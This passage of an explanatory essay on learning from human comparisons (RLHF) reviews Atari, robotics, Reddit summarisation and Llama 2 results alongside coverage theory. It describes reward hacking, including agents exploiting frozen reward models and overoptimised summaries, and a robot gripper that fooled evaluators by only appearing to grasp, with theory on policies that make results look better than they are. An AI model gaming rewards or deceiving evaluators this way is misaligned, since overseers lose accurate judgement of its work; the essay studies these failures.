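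The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. On most of them, training on human labels worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

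Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall in Atari. Contractors made mistakes and disagreed with each other, which are faults of judgement. They also worked at uneven rates, so many labels could cover only a narrow range of the agent's behaviour. Even perfectly accurate contractors could cause this coverage problem.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, again found that human labels were clearly worse than synthetic ones in three of nine games. Their annotators, meaning to help, tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The predictor then gave high reward to those situations, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

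### Comparisons only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the agent kept learning from a predictor that received no new labels.

This version performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that the predictor has to estimate the reward in situations on which it has had no feedback. When the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots.

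The labels in this experiment were synthetic, so bad judgement wasn't the cause. The software that produced them would always have ranked a winning shot above an endless rally, but it compared too few such pairs. A pessimistic method might have avoided the strange rallies, but the early clips don't cover good Pong play, so the method wouldn't have been guaranteed to play well.

Fresh comparisons solve this because they cover what the agent currently does. As the agent improves, its clips show better behaviour, which the evaluator can also rank. The evaluator can prefer the Hopper's first backward lurch even if it isn't a backflip, as long as it looks more like one than the clip beside it.

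Kim, Yun and colleagues have since proved a version of this for the kind of training used on language models (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, 2026). They compare methods limited to samples from the initial policy with a form of DPO that draws a new batch from the latest policy in each round. In the worst case, the methods limited to initial samples need about 100 times as many comparisons to cut the error to a tenth. With fresh samples, the same reduction takes only a few more rounds of the same size, because each update produces a policy that covers the target better. The proof assumes noisy but unbiased Bradley-Terry labels and a linear model. Each batch must also exceed a minimum size, which can be very large if the starting policy covers the target badly.

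In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress in the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Random play in these games almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so the evaluator had little to choose between when comparing clips. This is the sampling limit described in the opening section. People can play both games, and demonstrations recorded from human play greatly helped the agents get past this limit.

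The demonstrations didn't limit the agents' performance either. In Pong and Enduro, agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons beat the human demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues note that even perfect imitation couldn't have achieved this. The Enduro demonstrator played rather poorly, and the agent still beat them, though it did worse with the demonstrations than it would have without them.

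Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed. The reward models had learned from comparisons of good play, but the new agents found loopholes that the original agents hadn't. When labelling continued throughout training, annotators could mark down the exploitation of loopholes as soon as it became common, and the team found no lasting case of it.

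### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

Continued labelling corrects the predictor only if the evaluators notice what is wrong. OpenAI reports a case in which they didn't. A robot meant to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators compared these clips with others and evidently preferred them.

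Lack of coverage can't explain this failure, because the agent produced the behaviour and people compared it. The false grasp is a physical version of answer D in the crash example. Pessimism probably wouldn't have corrected it, and neither would more comparisons from the same camera.

The failure does not require any intention to deceive, although OpenAI describes policies that "trick the evaluators". The policy earned the reward for grasping by placing the gripper in front of the object, which was presumably easier than picking the object up.

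OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge how far the gripper was from the object. Someone standing beside a real robot would have seen that distance at once. The evaluators were no more skilled at grasping or judging than before, so their competence therefore depends on what they can see as well as what they know. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the false grasp occurred or how completely the lines fixed the problem.

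In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) cite the robot hand as an early example of a general problem. They model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from prior beliefs. Ordinary RLHF then favours whatever looks best to that evaluator. The authors prove that, under certain conditions, a resulting policy that falls short of the best one makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. The same can happen with text when a language model's answer persuades an evaluator who has no time to check it.

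## Reddit summaries: a model preferred to the human texts it was first trained on

People write summaries all the time, so a model's summaries can be compared directly with human ones, which was not possible with the Hopper's backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to imitate human-written summaries, trained them further on comparisons, and then asked evaluators whether they preferred the models' summaries to the human ones.

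### Posts, summaries and comparisons

The demonstrations were summaries from Reddit, a forum where people often add a one- or two-sentence summary to their long posts, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The team kept only posts that a general reader could follow and whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which left 123,169. They set about 5% aside for testing and fine-tuned GPT-style models on the rest.

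About 80 contractors then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Some summaries came from the supervised models, some from models already trained on earlier comparisons, and some from the people who wrote the posts. Judging by the batches Stiennon and colleagues list, about 44% of the training pairs included the poster's own summary. The sampling policy $\mu$ was therefore a mixture of models and forum users.

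The human demonstrations were summaries that forum users had written for their own reasons. Paid contractors judged them by OpenAI's definition of quality, which was how well a summary of fewer than 48 tokens conveys the post to someone who won't read it. Many posters had probably never thought about that standard. A TL;DR can serve its author's purpose as a joke, a plea or a teaser.

The team fitted a reward model to about 65,000 human comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train the supervised model to write summaries with higher predicted reward. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, this stage ran for a million episodes, and the model summarised one Reddit post in each. The reward model therefore scored roughly 15 summaries for every comparison a person had made.

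### Win rates against the posters

If a model imitated the posters perfectly, evaluators would prefer its summaries to theirs half the time. The largest supervised model, with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), won 43% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries. A model trained on human feedback won 61% with only 1.3 billion parameters, and another trained the same way with 6.7 billion won 70%.

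Length accounts for some of that preference, because the contractors tended to favor longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the length limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts which summary is preferred, based on which model wrote it and the ratio of the two lengths, then calculated the win rate at equal length. The larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains about a quarter of its margin over 50%.

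Contractors also rated summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave full marks overall to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. The clearest improvement was in how much of the post's important information was included.

A further experiment helps to explain the improvement. The team used best-of-N sampling, selecting summaries with either a reward model or ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human reference. Selecting by ROUGE therefore picks the sample most like the demonstration. Summaries selected this way stopped improving sooner, and at a clearly lower quality, than those selected by the reward models. Evaluators evidently preferred some of the other samples to those closest to the posters' wording.

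One reason to discount the win rates a little is that the contractors who judged the finished models apparently came from the same pool as those who supplied the training comparisons. A model trained on a group's choices should please that group more than a model trained on strangers' forum posts, even if the group's tastes are odd. The results show that the model improved by the contractors' standard, but whether that means the summaries were better depends on how good the standard was.

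### Whether the contractors were good judges

For its earlier *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI told contractors only to check that summaries were accurate. They preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, which are reliably accurate, and the model learned to copy. After 60,000 labels, the model matched the contractors' preferences but not the researchers'.

For the Reddit project, the team hired contractors through third-party vendor sites and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with individual contractors and checked how often they agreed. On a sample of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points).

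The contractors therefore predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. But the researchers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of pairs, so many of these choices must have been close or a matter of taste. Measuring agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups make. This isn't very worrying for summaries of short forum posts, which are easier to judge than most tasks because the evaluator can read the whole post in a minute and check the summary against it.

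The reward model added some error of its own by preferring longer summaries more strongly than the contractors it learned from. Contractors made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of evaluators preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the larger reward model. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.

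### News articles

The team next gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, although it had collected comparisons only for summaries of Reddit posts. The articles were more than twice as long as the posts and very different in style. The feedback-trained models still wrote good short summaries, and the larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

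Stiennon and colleagues describe the models' summaries as nearly as good as the human references, while OpenAI says evaluators rated the larger model's summaries higher than the references once length was taken into account. Both statements are correct, because the models had learned to write very short summaries and evaluators gave longer ones credit for containing more. The right comparison depends on how long a summary the reader wants.

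The transfer makes it less likely that the models had only learned tricks for pleasing readers of Reddit posts. It is weaker evidence about how the models compare with human ability, because the news references were easy to beat. Evaluators preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human reference, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked these judgements. A supervised model, trained only to imitate the references, also beat them when it was set to choose its most probable words, largely by copying from the article.

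This last result also suggests that a model trained by imitation can sometimes do better than the people it imitates. A model that always chooses likely words may avoid individual writers' lapses, and so do better than the average demonstration.

### What beating a Reddit user shows

The Reddit models wrote clearly better summaries than the demonstrations they learned from. But ordinary forum users wrote those demonstrations, and a careful editor paid to write a 48-token summary for a stranger would presumably have done better than most of them.

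Stiennon and colleagues report no test against expert or better-paid writers. They also didn't train a supervised model on high-quality demonstrations collected with a similar budget, because they considered it too expensive. Such a model would have helped separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of paying people to care about quality. The edits come closest to a test of better writing, but they show only that contractors could improve an existing summary.

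OpenAI says that the models have "likely not reached human-level performance", because the reference summaries in both datasets fell short of the best that people can write. It also reports that when it varied the strength of optimisation, the best resulting summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the posters' own summaries. By the reward model's estimate, about one poster in a hundred wrote a summary at least as good as these. The reward model is imperfect and the estimate is crude, but it suggests that the summarisation model consistently wrote at a level that forum users reach only occasionally.

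### Later models against better writers

More recent models have been compared with stronger human summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The documents were Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded research talks and European Union laws. The human summaries came from professional annotators, crowd workers and subject experts.

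Crowd workers who had passed a test judged the summaries. Five people with doctorates in relevant fields first rated 20 examples each. Candidates had to match the expert's ratings closely on all four measures of quality, and 167 of 787 passed. For each of 1,820 documents, three of them ranked the six summaries without knowing which one a human had written. The human summary ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while GPT-5.4's and Claude's read more smoothly.

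Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because a single overall judgement mixes fluency with content. This doesn't fully fit their own results, since their win rates also come from overall rankings. Perhaps rating every summary for informativeness and faithfulness made the evaluators pay more attention to content when ranking. The choice of writers also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study of news summaries, which Liu and colleagues cite, evaluators found models broadly comparable with freelance professionals.

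Some of the comparisons weren't quite equal. For the research talks, the human summary was the paper's abstract, written by people who knew far more about the work than anyone could learn from a recording. But when the team commissioned new human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

In these tests, people could both write the better summary and recognise it, so a lack of either skill doesn't explain why the models lost. The study doesn't show whether the models ever sample summaries that good, because it used a single output from each model, generated with settings that favour the most probable words. A best-of-N test would have sampled many outputs and let the evaluators choose.

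The gap is smaller in medicine, where the writers are experts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital in April 2025, in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were the model's. Total scores didn't differ significantly. The physicians' summaries were more complete and the model's more concise. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries outright. Similar average scores can hide failures concentrated in a few patients.

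In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), evaluators preferred the specialists' summary in 26 of 50 cases and a summary from one of three models in the rest. The best model, Claude Sonnet, did not differ significantly from the specialists on any of four scales. But the specialists' lead in usefulness, 0.8 points out of 10, narrowly missed significance, and a larger study might well have confirmed it.

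None of these studies supports the claim that models summarise better than skilled people. They also don't show that human writing limits how well models can summarise, because the models lost for reasons that would apply equally without human demonstrations.

### Pushing the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training relies too heavily on the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a summary $a$ of a post $x$ earned

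$$R(x,a)=r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has moved. A smaller $\beta$ allows it to move further.

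The team trained a series of policies with different values of $\beta$ and had contractors compare their summaries with the posters'. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising, but the contractors' preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

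OpenAI illustrates the effect with a post by a 28-year-old who wonders if he is too old to take up gymnastics. The moderately optimised policy writes a readable summary with one silly mistake, asking if it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". The heavily optimised policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and becomes abusive. Many of its other summaries end in nearly the same rude phrase, whatever the post is about.

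This limit arose because the reward model predicted poorly on text unlike anything in its training data, which is the problem of poor coverage set out in the crash example. Neither human writing nor human judgement imposed it. The posters wrote far better summaries than these, as did the same model at an earlier stage of training, and the contractors saw at once that these summaries were bad.

The heavily optimised samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. The model samples used to train that earlier version of the reward model seem to have come from policies with a divergence of at most about 3 from a supervised model. At a divergence of 3, a typical summary is about 20 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. At 250, it is about $10^{108}$ times as likely, so the coverage coefficient measured against the supervised model must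 be at least that large. By comparison, keeping the best of a thousand samples gives a divergence of at most about 7.

A direct test of this explanation would be to have people compare the abusive summaries with ordinary ones, add those comparisons to the data and retrain the reward model. The team didn't report doing this. Retraining would very probably have removed that phrase, since evaluators would have rejected it nearly every time, but further training might then have produced some other kind of text that the reward model overrates. A strong enough penalty avoids the problem, but the reward model's scores couldn't be used to set its strength, because they kept rising after the summaries had begun to get worse. The researchers found where the decline began by asking people to read the summaries.

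## Llama 2-Chat: comparing answers better than one's own

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models, in 2023. *Llama 2*, the paper about it, argues in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision" that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Meta's researchers think comparisons avoid this limit, because the model may write answers that even the best annotators wouldn't, and annotators can still say which of two such answers is better.

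### 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons

Many of the researchers initially preferred demonstrations, because a whole written answer carries more information than a choice between two. The team started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the answer. They stopped collecting demonstrations once they had 27,540.

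To check quality, the team compared 180 of the handwritten answers with samples from the model trained on them. To their surprise, the samples were often competitive, so they moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 weekly batches, about 51 for every demonstration. They also marked how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The reward models also learned from public comparison data, some of which compared forum answers written by people.

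Meta trained five successive versions on this feedback. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on best-of-N answers so that it gives similar answers on the first attempt. At this stage, Meta sampled answers only from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models to imitate the chosen answers, so they could learn from responses they might rarely have sampled themselves.

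### What Meta measured and what it only posited

"Beyond Human Supervision" makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that comparisons remove bad answers. Annotators' writing varies a lot, and a model that imitates it also learns their careless work. The second is that the model's best answers are better than the annotators' best. Removing bad answers can improve a model a good deal without taking it past the best annotator. In the crash example, a model that dropped the annotators' useless advice and kept their workaround would rise from 0.3 to 1 without ever writing the correct fix.

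| Claim in *Llama 2* | Support that Meta gives |
|---|---|
| Samples from the supervised model are often as good as handwritten answers | A manual check of 180 examples, with no counts |
| Later versions give fewer of the worst answers | A chart of how answers shifted from version to version |
| Annotators differ less when comparing than when writing | None; the researchers say "arguably" |
| The model can write what the best annotators would not | None; they say it "has the potential" |
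| RLHF is what makes language models superior writers | "We posit", with two outside studies cited |

The chart supports the first kind of improvement, though not very strongly if its scores come from Meta's own reward models, because training aims to raise those scores. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, chose the latest version over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the largest model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% ties, which leaves ChatGPT ahead on about 32.5%. But these comparisons with ChatGPT don't show how Llama 2-Chat compares with the people who wrote its demonstrations.

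Meta reports no test of the finished model against its annotators. The closest is the check of 180 examples, which found the model's answers roughly as good as people's, but that was before any training on comparisons. Meta also doesn't say whether the researchers knew which answers a person had written. A proper test would have taken fairly little work. The best annotators could have answered some new prompts, and other people could have compared those answers with the model's without knowing which was which. Stiennon and colleagues had already run a similar test against Reddit posters.

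"Capped" is also a little too strong. The model had been trained on two trillion tokens of text before it saw any demonstrations, and many of the people who wrote that text knew far more than the annotators. A few thousand demonstrations probably teach a model more about how to answer than about what to say, so it could answer a chemistry question in an annotator's style with knowledge that no annotator had. The cap would hold strictly for a model that imitated the annotators perfectly and drew on nothing else.

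### Why a fixed set of comparisons goes stale

Coverage theory helps explain why Meta kept collecting new comparisons as its chat model changed. The pessimistic methods described earlier need the data to cover only one policy, the comparator. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage, and they conjecture that ordinary RLHF does too.

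They define two stronger conditions. Global coverage requires a number $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $a$,

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the least likely response under the sampling policy $\mu$, so $\mu$ must give every possible response with probability at least $1/C$. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{901}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. $C$ must be at least that large, so no real dataset comes close to useful global coverage. Partial coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of $\mu$.

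Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas partial coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model. Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the sampling policy never gives the third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the first two, so shifting the same fraction of each to the third doesn't change the loss. This can happen even when the rewards that DPO implies are almost exactly right. If the penalty strength is 0.1 and both implied rewards are too low by 0.05, the first two responses keep $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the probability, and the other 39% goes to the third, which nobody has judged.

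The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF avoids this because it samples from the policy in training and measures its drift on those samples. Once the policy starts giving the third response, the penalty applies. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20, which still allows a policy that always gives a response the starting model gives once in 485 million samples. Partial coverage is a much weaker condition than global coverage, but $C$ can still be very large.

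"Online" in this result means that the policy produces new samples and a fixed reward model scores them, but nobody makes new comparisons. The samples can help even without scores. The team showed this by adding a penalty to ordinary DPO for drift from the starting model, measured on fresh samples. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The model's KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49.

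In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give two figures for how far apart policies can be in practice. The first comes from a chart in Bai and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's assistant. During training, the average ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the starting model's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. With a coefficient of that size, the bounds from the crash example would require billions of times as much data as they do for a well-covered policy. The second is the average KL divergence between two of Google's Gemma chat models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters, which they measured as 456.4 on 15,000 prompts. So even a model from the same family can be a poor source of responses for training another.

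Ratios for exact wordings probably overstate the problem, but Ye and colleagues conclude that developers are unlikely to find the best policy from a dataset collected in advance, and recommend collecting new preferences during training. In their experiment, a model trained with three rounds of new preferences beat the best offline model in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the same model that had supplied the training labels. Against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as judge, the iteratively trained model won 17.7% of comparisons and the offline model won 9.4%. The iterative method sampled four responses per prompt while the offline methods sampled two, so some of the gain may come from having more responses to choose from.

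### How resampling moves coverage

New samples can bring a very rare answer within reach. Suppose an excellent reply to a bug report explains the error message, gives a working fix and includes a test. If the model does each of these in 1% of its responses, independently of the others, it does all three in one response in a million. A batch of 10,000 pairs will probably contain no such reply.

Evaluators can still reward the features one at a time, because each appears in about 200 responses, and they don't have to write or imagine a complete reply first. If training on these comparisons raises each feature to 10%, one response in a thousand is complete, and the next 10,000 pairs should contain about 20 complete replies. If another round raises each feature to 60%, more than a fifth of responses are complete. The coverage coefficient for a policy that always gives the complete reply falls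 from 1,000,000 to 1,000 after the first round and to about 5 after the second.

A good reward model might learn from the first batch that all three features are desirable and steer the model to the complete reply with no further labels. But it would be extrapolating, because no one would have judged a reply with all three. Such a reply might be too long, or its test might contradict its fix. A second batch lets people check for these problems. Resampling helps much less if each feature is worthless without the others, because evaluators then have no reason to prefer a reply with only one of them. Christiano and colleagues' method ran into this difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge.

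Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this process, which they call the coverage improvement principle. Their analysis suggests collecting many comparisons early, when coverage is bad, and many again at the end, when the aim is precision. Meta's early batches were its smallest. They grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, partly because more annotators joined. Meta partly made up for the small early batches by first training its reward models on public data.

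Resampling can also lose kinds of good answers that earlier samples included. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2-Chat only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Presumably the newer samples contained too little good verse to maintain that skill. The researchers report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

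RLHF also changed how the model responded to temperature, a setting that controls how varied its choice of words is. Raising the temperature still produced varied answers to creative prompts, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual prompts at any temperature. This is welcome if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, drawing more samples will rarely produce a better one for the evaluator to choose.

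Better coverage also doesn't correct bad judgement. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels don't follow the true preferences, the policy converges on the preferences of whoever supplies the labels.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Meta's researchers use an analogy to defend the part of their argument about people. Few of us are accomplished artists, they write, but "our ability to appreciate and critique art remains intact". The idea has been common in work on learning from feedback for years. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour.

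Painting is a favourable case for the analogy because a viewer can see the whole work, and whether the viewer likes it is a large part of what makes it good. Judging whether a painting is a forgery is much harder, and enjoying it doesn't help. Meta's tests also lean towards favourable tasks. The helpfulness prompts covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and conversation, but no coding or reasoning problems.

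In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The best-known support for the premise comes from a class of problems in computer science called NP. Their solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some are very slow to find. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less effort than solving the puzzle. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that checking is easy for other problems.

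For some problems, judging an answer is harder than producing one. A beginner can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Writing is easier here because the programmer chooses the program. Demonstrators have a similar advantage, since they can stick to methods they understand, whereas evaluators have to judge whatever the model produced. A careful programmer might write a safe 50-line script in an hour but need a week to be sure that a stranger's 5,000-line program is safe.

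Evaluators in RLHF have an easier task than full verification. They only have to say which of two responses is better, and one obvious fault may settle it. This is a good reason to expect comparisons to work well early in training, when obvious faults are common. The reason weakens as the model improves, because training removes the faults evaluators can see and leaves the ones they can't. Developers may then need to help evaluators.

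I think the premise should be stated separately for each task, not as a general rule about which activity is harder. For comparisons to train a model to write better than its annotators, the annotators only need to recognise some answers as better than anything they would have written. This is compatible with Wentworth's objection. People can clearly recognise better answers in this way for poems and backflips, but it is much less clear that they can for a long proof or a large piece of software.

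### Pairs that are nearly tied

Meta's data gives some indication of where comparisons become hard. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested how often its reward models picked the response the annotator had preferred. The table shows the results for the helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs and the safety model on safety pairs.

| Annotator's verdict on the preferred response | Helpfulness | Safety |
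|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so on near-ties the reward models did little better than chance. The scores measure how often a model agreed with an annotator, and nobody checked either against an independent standard, so the 54.7% figure doesn't show how often annotators were right. Annotators had to choose even when they were unsure. If they chose almost at random, even a perfect reward model would score close to 50%. But the score could equally be low because annotators saw a real difference that the reward model missed.

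Some separate evidence suggests that people find these pairs hard too. Meta reports that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different. In its final evaluations, three people rated each pair, and Meta measured their agreement with a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models were closely matched. Agreement on the safety of Llama 2-Chat's answers averaged 0.92.

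Near-ties also became much more common as the project went on. Meta attributes this to better models giving annotators two equally good responses. That is probably part of it, but annotators who had reached the limit of their judgement would give the same rating. Someone who can't tell the workaround from the correct fix in the crash example would mark the pair "unsure", although one answer is worth twice as much as the other. To separate the two explanations, Meta could have asked experts to compare a sample of the near-ties. If the experts also saw no difference, the responses were probably about equally good.

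### When preference is the standard, and when it is evidence

Whether an annotator can be wrong depends on the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them. In the second, their judgements are evidence about something else, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. In the third, annotators have the authority to decide because they represent the public, much as a jury or legislature does, and their decision needn't match an independently correct answer.

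One of the prompts Meta's annotators wrote asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten chemical elements. If the user prefers one poem's rhythm, that preference can't be mistaken, so the evaluator's reward equals the true value and the judgement terms in the earlier split of the loss disappear. A model could then write poems that the user likes far more than any they could write themselves, and the art analogy would apply in full. But a preference for the poem that puts carbon before boron is a mistake, and a model trained on many such preferences would learn the wrong order.

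Even for rhythm, an annotator's taste is the standard only if the poem is for the annotator. Meta's annotators followed the company's guidelines and worked on behalf of future users, so their choices mostly stood in for someone else's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* assigns questions of style mainly to the designers, partly because the model represents their company. On that view, an annotator who loves exclamation marks can misjudge style by misjudging what the designers want.

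Political questions can involve both a fact and a decision about how a model should behave. Who won the 2020 American presidential election is a matter of fact, but according to the same paper, representative public input should determine whether a model answers or declines. Annotators chosen for their knowledge would suit the factual question but could not replace a random sample of the public for the decision, or the reverse.

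The roles also change how to interpret disagreement. Agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 would suggest a good deal of error if helpfulness were a single fact. If it is partly taste, some of the disagreement reflects what different people want, and averaging the labels loses that information. Meta collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety but did not divide helpfulness further. When one poem scans better and the other has the elements in the right order, the annotator gives a single verdict that doesn't record which quality decided it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends collecting separate judgements on such qualities, from annotators suited to each. People able to check accuracy could then judge it, and developers could see whether a model had improved in accuracy or only in style.

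## Forum answers and chess games: when people did produce the data

Some preference datasets compare answers that people wrote. The sampling policy $\mu$ is then a population of people, and a guarantee based on the data extends only to the kind of answer those people gave. Human writing limits the model here, but how strictly depends on the training method. The limit is exact for one method, while others have produced models that outperform everyone in their data.

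### Votes on forum answers

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains about 385,000 comparisons of comments on Reddit. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), they come from 18 of the site's forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each comparison pairs two people's replies to the same post, and other users' votes decide which is better. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

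Early comments have longer to collect votes, so comparing raw scores would favour them. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that SHP labels a comment as preferred only if it scored higher than the other and had not been visible for longer. If a comment posted at noon has 40 points and one posted at three o'clock has 55, the later comment is preferred. If the scores are the other way round, SHP leaves the pair out. The first comment on a post can therefore lose comparisons but never win one, and if no later comment outscores it, it doesn't appear in the data.

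The preference label doesn't show whether a comment won by one vote or a thousand. *VPO* (2024) restores this information by using the two scores to calculate a target probability for each preference. It also follows the usual practice of taking at most five pairs from each post, since some posts attract many comments.

Meta's data for training Llama 2's reward models included 74,882 comparisons from SHP and 1,038,480 from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users also write the answers and vote on them. Meta's own annotators supplied another 1,418,091. Forum answers account for about 38% of the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta lists. Their share of the training was probably somewhat smaller, because Meta used only a sample of the public data for its helpfulness model.

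These human texts helped the reward models learn to score answers, but the answers that Llama 2-Chat learned to give came from Llama 2's own samples. The chat model was therefore not limited to what forum users could write.

### What forum data can guarantee

If a pessimistic learner were trained only on the forum comparisons, its guarantee would cover any policy whose answers forum users give reasonably often. That includes policies much better than the average user, and even some that no single user could match.

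To see why, treat the forum as a mixture of writers, where writer $i$ contributes a share $w_i$ of the answers to each question. The probability that the forum produces an answer is then at least $w_i$ times the probability that writer $i$ produces it, so

$$\mu(a\mid x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(a\mid x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\mu_i(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{w_i}$$

If a forum has a hundred writers who post equally often, each an expert in a different subject, then a policy that imitates the relevant expert on every question has a coverage coefficient of at most 100. Each of its answers is one that somebody on the forum would write, though no single writer there could write them all.

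On real forums, most questions get only a few answers, so the learner has to generalise from one question to another. The guarantee also concerns the voters' reward, so if most voters can't tell the expert from a confident amateur, the learner may copy the amateur.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out what standard preference training aims for when people write every response. If the starting model exactly matches people's writing, $p_H$, the ideal result of training is

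$$p_P(a\mid x)\;\propto\;p_H(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

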